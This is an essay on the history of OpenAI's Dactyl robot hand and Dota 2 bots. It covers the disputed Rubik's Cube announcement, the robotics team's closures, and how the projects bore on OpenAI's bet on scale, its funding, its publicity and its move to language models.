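OpenAI's announcement began by claiming that it had trained two neural networks "to solve the Rubik's Cube with a human-like robot hand". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI hype, called this misleading and posted a list of objections on Twitter on October 19, 2019. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) summarised them. His main objection was that a ready-made algorithm had solved the puzzle. He also objected to the low success rate, the special cube and hand, and the lack of evidence that the skill extended to other objects. He thought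 the work itself was impressive and suggested the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

The computer supplier Exxact defended OpenAI on its blog, pointing out that both the paper and the announcement prominently mentioned Kociemba's algorithm. The announcement names the algorithm where it describes the method and explains its role in a footnote, so an expert would have understood. But the opening sentence credits the neural networks with solving the cube, and most people take "solving" a puzzle to mean working out the answer. The Washington Post, at least, seems to have taken it that way. Its headline, as cited in The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed*, was that the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its Own – Just Like A Human".

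Marcus had a stronger case on the sensors. The announcement included the Giiker cube in a list of prototypes, but didn't mention that the 60% and 20% figures depended on it. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who led the robotics team, replied that the team had weaker results without sensors and that better vision should improve them. When Marcus wrote that the success rate for a full solve without sensors was zero, Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." But in OpenAI's own paper, the hand finished none of its ten trials with cameras alone, which supports Marcus. Ten failures don't prove that it could never succeed, but Zaremba offered no other result in the reply Wiltz quotes.

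Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was "surprised and saddened" by what he considered bad-faith criticism. Marcus replied that his criticism was "facts". Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told his Twitter followers that the research was interesting and that he generally liked demonstrations. But he disliked the use of "weapons-grade press releases" as the main way of spreading research.

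Roboticists were more interested in whether the method would work for other tasks. Marcin Andrychowicz of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that he expected it to lead to widespread adoption of robots, since few rigid objects are more complicated than a Rubik's Cube. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT said the 2018 transfer from simulation to reality had amazed her, and Dmitry Berenson of the University of Michigan called the Rubik's Cube "a really hard problem". But both doubted that the method would produce general-purpose robots. Berenson argued that OpenAI had done a lot of separate engineering for each task, and that real tasks vary in more ways than anyone can simulate. Kaelbling objected that the system learned largely from scratch, whereas a person learning to whisk already knows how to move an arm.

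OpenAI's own results give Berenson's argument considerable support. The hand needed extra training to turn a prism instead of a block, and it never rotated a sphere more than a few times. Changes to the equipment cut the 2018 network's average by almost 80%. ADR made the system less sensitive to such changes, but someone still had to build a simulation and define the rewards for each new task.

TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning helped robots solve Rubik's Cube* (2019) raised a related objection to OpenAI's remark that children need several years to become dexterous enough to solve the cube one-handed. The comparison could suggest that the robot hand was almost as dexterous as a person, even though it had learned only one skill, while a child learns many.

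### OpenAI leaves robotics and returns

OpenAI later closed the robotics team. Zaremba revealed the closure on a Weights & Biases podcast, *What could make AI conscious?*, and Oitzman (2021) covered it on July 20 in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*. *Bye Bye Bots*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the closure to October 2020, a year after the Rubik's Cube announcement.

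Zaremba attributed the robotics team's disbanding to a shortage of data. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes him as saying that OpenAI could make "gigantic progress" wherever it had data, and that many other fields had plenty. The team had hoped to go very far with reinforcement learning and self-generated data. Zaremba still believed in that approach for robotics, but thought it lacked some components needed for artificial general intelligence. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) suggested that OpenAI might develop more capable systems through language and code, then apply them to robots.

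By 2026 OpenAI was building robots again, this time with its own hardware. It was advertising 27 robotics jobs on September 19, up from 11 in May, according to *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The work included designing gears and collecting data from robots in the real world, which would address the data shortage Zaremba had described. In October, Parvez reported in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (2026) that Sam Altman considered the robot's "brain" harder to make than its body. Altman also hinted at a demonstration in 2027, according to *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026).

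Then, in November, OpenAI disbanded its robotics team for a second time. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported that the researchers had moved to other teams as the company's general-purpose models began to run robots. This was almost the opposite of the reason Zaremba gave in 2021, which was that other fields were moving faster than robotics. Now the models from those fields were taking over the robotics work.

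### Learned hand control since Dactyl

Other researchers kept using the approach behind Dactyl. For *DeXtreme* (2022), a team trained a hand in a GPU-based simulator to turn a cube, again with domain randomization and an LSTM, then transferred the skill to a real hand. The mismatch between simulation and reality was still a research problem in December 2025, when *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* cited both of OpenAI's papers on the hand.

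*Fingers as Legs* (Katzschmann, September 2026) described a human-like hand that carries its own power and computer and walks on its fingers. After reinforcement learning in a simulator, the real hand could crawl, steer, recover from falls, press a series of keys without vision and push an object to a target. Dactyl's hand, by contrast, worked inside a cage of cameras. But Katzschmann's hand used a separate policy for each task, so Berenson's objection remains.

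The hardware is also still a problem. Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics told IEEE Spectrum that many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture. In *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, Lee (2026) quoted the magazine's own conclusion in October that hands that fit everything into a human shape are fragile, expensive or both, and for now suit only research and demonstrations. Rodriguez's company has an interest in the question, since its Atlas robot uses a simpler, four-fingered hand, but OpenAI also had trouble with breakages in 2018.

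General-purpose models haven't yet solved the control problem either. Huxiu reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 did very well on coarse robot tasks but succeeded only 10% of the time on a puzzle that required precise contact and force control.

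## What the demonstrations did for OpenAI before GPT-3

OpenAI closed its first robotics team in October 2020, four months after it had begun selling access to GPT-3, a program that writes text. For most of the previous three years, games and robots had been OpenAI's best-known work, though neither brought in revenue. The projects could have taught OpenAI something about AI, helped it raise money for computers, or attracted attention and staff.

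Much of the evidence comes from private emails that OpenAI and Elon Musk released while fighting in court over whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Each side chose emails that helped its case, but they are still better evidence of what people thought in 2017 and 2018 than interviews given years later, after language models had made the company famous.

### The lesson about scale

In its June 2018 announcement of the Dota 2 team, OpenAI wrote that its bots had learned long-term planning "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". Reinforcement learning researchers, including OpenAI's own, had generally believed that learning from rewards minutes away would require new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets goals for another. OpenAI instead ran PPO, an existing algorithm, on far more computers. The bots' training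 gave half weight to a reward five minutes away, while the longest equivalent delay in the original PPO paper was half a second.

A private email supports OpenAI's claim to have been surprised. On April 23, 2018, Shivon Zilis, who worked with OpenAI and kept Musk informed about it, wrote to him that five-on-five Dota was "looking better than anticipated", according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?*. She was relaying what Sam Altman had told her, and she added that the bots' sharp improvement was apparently making some staff worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive sooner than they had thought.

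But OpenAI's leaders had begun to bet on scale well before that. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that huge computer clusters played "a less important role". By June 2017 he was writing that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. OpenAI (2024) published these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Dota was part of the reason for the change. Every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and adding more made the bot better. But the bots were not OpenAI's only evidence that scale worked. In July, Sutskever also pointed to Google, which had used about 100 times the usual computing power to design a single image classifier, and to Facebook, which had spread one training run efficiently over 256 GPUs.

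Szymon Sidor, one of the project's researchers, gave a similar account in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). He said that scaling up existing algorithms was usually the fastest way to improve the bot, and that the team had spent perhaps a few person-weeks on machine learning science and the rest of its time on engineering. A colleague had spent three months writing a bot by hand, and a learned bot beat it after a week or two of work.

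Greg Brockman later gave a simpler account on the podcast Cheeky Pint, apparently in 2025. He recalled colleagues training a small bot on 16 cores, then 32, and doubling its performance each time they doubled the computing power. He said OpenAI hadn't set out to prove that scale worked, but that it was "what we observed". In 2017, though, he had told Y Combinator that the steady gains on the office scoreboard came partly from longer training and partly from new ideas, such as adding a feature or removing an unnecessary component.

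One of Brockman's stories on Cheeky Pint also shows how much staff intervened. At The International in August 2017, after the one-on-one bot lost a game to Pajkatt, overnight retraining produced a version that lured opponents into attacking it. This made it very strong later in a game but weak at the start, so the team joined it to an older bot that played the opening. More computing power clearly helped, but staff were also fixing bugs, redesigning the network and combining bots by hand. Brockman doesn't always give Dota a large place in OpenAI's history. He discussed the company's early years at length in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in 2026 without mentioning the project.

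The robot hand added evidence that the same method could work on very different problems. In a February 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, explained why controlling the hand and playing Dota were similar problems for a computer. A hand has 20 or 30 joints to move, and a Dota player has 10 to 20 main actions. The hand can't sense an object's whole shape at once, just as the player can't see the whole map.

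OpenAI kept using PPO after it retired the bots. In September 2019 its researchers used the algorithm to adjust GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to people's preferences. People picked the best of several pieces of text, and the researchers trained a second network to predict their choices. PPO then changed GPT-2 so that its text scored higher with the second network, while a penalty kept it from drifting too far from its original writing. OpenAI later used much the same method for InstructGPT and the first version of ChatGPT. It had published PPO in July 2017, when its tests were on much smaller problems, and might have tried it on language even without the Dota bots. But the bots gave OpenAI two years of practice at running PPO on a very large scale.

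### Money and computing power

In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which he estimated would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough to build AGI. "Increased funding needs will come lockstep with increased magnitude of results," he wrote to Musk and Brockman, naming Dota and the Rubik's Cube as the projects that would produce impressive results at the current level of computing power. OpenAI also made a public case for scaling up computing power. In May 2018, about six weeks before it announced the Dota team, it published an analysis showing that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012.

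On August 11, 2017, the night the one-on-one bot won on stage, Musk emailed the other founders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk meant creating a for-profit company. According to The News International's *Musk vs OpenAI*, Brockman connected the email to Musk's earlier remark that a major public achievement would mean it was "time to create a for-profit". Brockman also testified that Musk supported a for-profit especially after the Dota win (Miller, 2026).

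Musk and Brockman had discussed OpenAI's structure on July 13, before the Dota win, and on July 21 Brockman proposed that it become a for-profit in 2018. The win therefore can't have given the founders the idea, but it seems to have decided when they started negotiating. The talks collapsed after six weeks because Musk wanted control of the new company and the others refused. At the trial, Musk said he had supported a for-profit arm but not "stealing the charity". A jury sided with OpenAI on May 18, 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyers had argued both that Musk knew of the plans and that he had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle how much the Dota win mattered.

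Microsoft's response is a better test of whether the demonstrations could raise money. In 2016 Microsoft had agreed to provide $60 million of its Azure cloud computing for $10 million. In June 2017 Musk phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to ask for much more so that OpenAI could train its Dota bots. According to GeekWire, Musk emailed colleagues after the call that Nadella had promised only to discuss the request with his cloud team, and that he thought there was "a good chance" Microsoft would agree. Musk's lawyers, however, later wrote that Nadella had agreed.

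Nadella sent congratulations on the day of the win. A few weeks later Altman asked him to support the five-on-five project, which he thought would need about $300 million of computing at list prices. Altman predicted it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, calculated that the deal would cost the company about $150 million more than the existing contract and called it a "non-starter", according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. Altman then suggested a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games business. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the $35–50 million in extra credits OpenAI wanted. OpenAI turned to Google for the project's computing instead.

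OpenAI's first big public success, its one-on-one Dota 2 bot, failed to persuade the company that was already subsidising OpenAI. The bot also made the money problem worse, because the natural next step was a five-on-five team that needed at least ten times as much computing power per experiment. The win did not keep Musk's confidence for long either. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that the past five years had produced only two major demonstrations of working systems, AlphaZero from Google's DeepMind and OpenAI's own one-on-one bot, but Musk left the following month.

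In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the original nonprofit, that could take money from investors but limited their returns. That July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it, in exchange for exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial license to its technology. OpenAI changed its structure a month before the bots beat the world champions, and Microsoft signed three months before the robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube, so neither result can explain the decision that came before it.

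The April match could have influenced Microsoft, but its executives gave other reasons for investing in OpenAI. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that Google's progress had made him "very, very worried" (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Nadella forwarded the email to Microsoft's finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal. He later testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. He testified after ChatGPT had proved the investment right, so hindsight may have affected his memory, but OpenAI had released GPT-2 five months before the deal. Bill Gates, who had publicly praised the bots' teamwork in 2018, wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead.

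The demonstrations may have helped indirectly. Even while arguing against the Dota request, Scott wrote that OpenAI was "building credibility in the AI community very fast". An unknown laboratory would have found it harder to ask for a billion dollars, but that doesn't mean the bots brought in the money.

### Publicity and recruitment

The founders wanted publicity from the start. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that it needed a significant result within six to nine months. The result had to impress the best researchers everywhere, though it didn't have to be "a whopper breakthrough". In July 2017, when he and Brockman were planning the announcement of the one-on-one bot, Musk suggested that it play the best member of the team that won The International. Brockman had planned to announce beforehand that the bot had beaten the best player and then let visitors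 try it at a terminal, but he preferred Musk's idea.

In January 2018 Brockman listed what OpenAI had to build over the next three years, including a software team that would mix "algorithm development, public demonstrations, and safety". He added that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers. To some extent, public demonstrations took the place of the academic publications that laboratories usually use to build their reputations.

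OpenAI also had a scientific reason to play in public. Brockman told Y Combinator that a hard game was a good test because the result was so clear: "you know for sure that when you've done it, that you've done it." And because the matches were live, the company couldn't choose which attempt the audience saw, as it could with a video. In August 2018 the audience saw the bots lose twice. The robot hand never faced a comparable test, which may be one reason its critics focused on the wording of the announcement.

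OpenAI openly used the Dota project to recruit. In its June 2018 post, it invited readers to watch the August match online or in person and ended with "we're hiring". In the 2017 podcast, Altman said he often heard from people who dreamed of working at OpenAI but believed they needed a doctorate in AI first. Brockman, who hadn't finished college himself, replied that a good engineer could be productive there "from day one". Dota was a persuasive example because most of the work on it was engineering.

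It is hard to say whether the bots helped OpenAI recruit, because no one has published figures on how many applicants they attracted. OpenAI grew from about 40 people at the beginning of 2017 to 55 that July, before any bot had appeared in public, and planned to reach 100 by the end of 2018. Brockman claimed in January 2018 that OpenAI had the most talented team in the field and "the reputation for it as well", but he was trying to keep Musk involved.

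Some people at Microsoft thought the publicity was the wrong kind. Its marketing staff didn't want to support "machines beating humans", Zander wrote. Scott complained that Microsoft had gained little for its brand from the collaboration. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research labs, suspected that OpenAI wanted to "show how AI can crush humans" because Musk wanted people to fear AI. Harry Shum, Microsoft's head of AI research, guessed instead that Altman wanted to compete with DeepMind, which had become famous by beating human champions at Go. Musk's emails fit Shum's guess better, since they repeatedly compared OpenAI with DeepMind and Google. These executives were deciding whether to pay for the project, whereas outside critics such as Zachary Lipton objected to the use of press releases to spread research.

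### The shift to language models

In 2017 and early 2018, OpenAI's leaders expected games and simulated worlds to lead to AGI. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that researchers would probably find the right algorithm by experimenting in "a competitive multiagent simulation", and that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. Six months later Brockman called self-play a "credible path" that Dota and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had validated.

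OpenAI was already working on language, though on a smaller scale. In the 2017 podcast, Brockman described a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. It had also learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones, which a slightly smaller network had not. Brockman didn't know what a larger one would do, because OpenAI couldn't yet run it. In June 2018, two weeks before the Dota announcement, OpenAI released its first GPT model, which learned from books in a similar way. Its lead author, Alec Radford, is also listed as a contributor to OpenAI Five.

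As late as December 2018, Altman put language third when he told Musk about OpenAI's plans. The first was a final Dota tournament on an unrestricted version of the game, after which OpenAI would consider its current kind of reinforcement learning "complete". The second was a set of robot-hand demonstrations, including the Rubik's Cube, in the first quarter of 2019. On language, he reported "fast progress" and hoped for short stories and "a good dialogue bot" within a year. Language ended up moving faster than the other two projects, as the tournament became a match against OG limited to 17 heroes and the cube took until October.

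GPT-2 came out in February 2019, two months after Altman's email and before both of the remaining demonstrations. OpenAI had put its bots in front of as many people as possible, but it held back the largest version of GPT-2 at first because it worried that people would misuse it. Miles Brundage of OpenAI's policy team told 80,000 Hours on the day of the release that the company was trying to set norms for what AI developers should disclose. The decision to hold back the model was controversial, and it brought OpenAI a lot of attention without a Dota match or a robot demonstration.

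OpenAI's shift to language models took about two years, from GPT-2 to the closing of the robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba's explanation was that OpenAI could advance fastest where it had plenty of data, and this accounts for much of the shift. A Dota bot needs a fast copy of the game and a hand-designed reward, and what it learns is of little use outside Dota. A language model can learn from text people have already written and then attempt many different tasks. OpenAI still believed that more computing power would produce better results, but for several years it stopped treating self-play as the main way to use that power.

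Language models also gave OpenAI something to sell. Brockman recalled on Cheeky Pint that after GPT-3 the company needed a product to keep raising money, and that staff listed about a hundred ideas. They decided instead to let other developers build on the model, a plan that felt "totally doomed" to him. OpenAI's first paying customer, as he remembers it, was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game.
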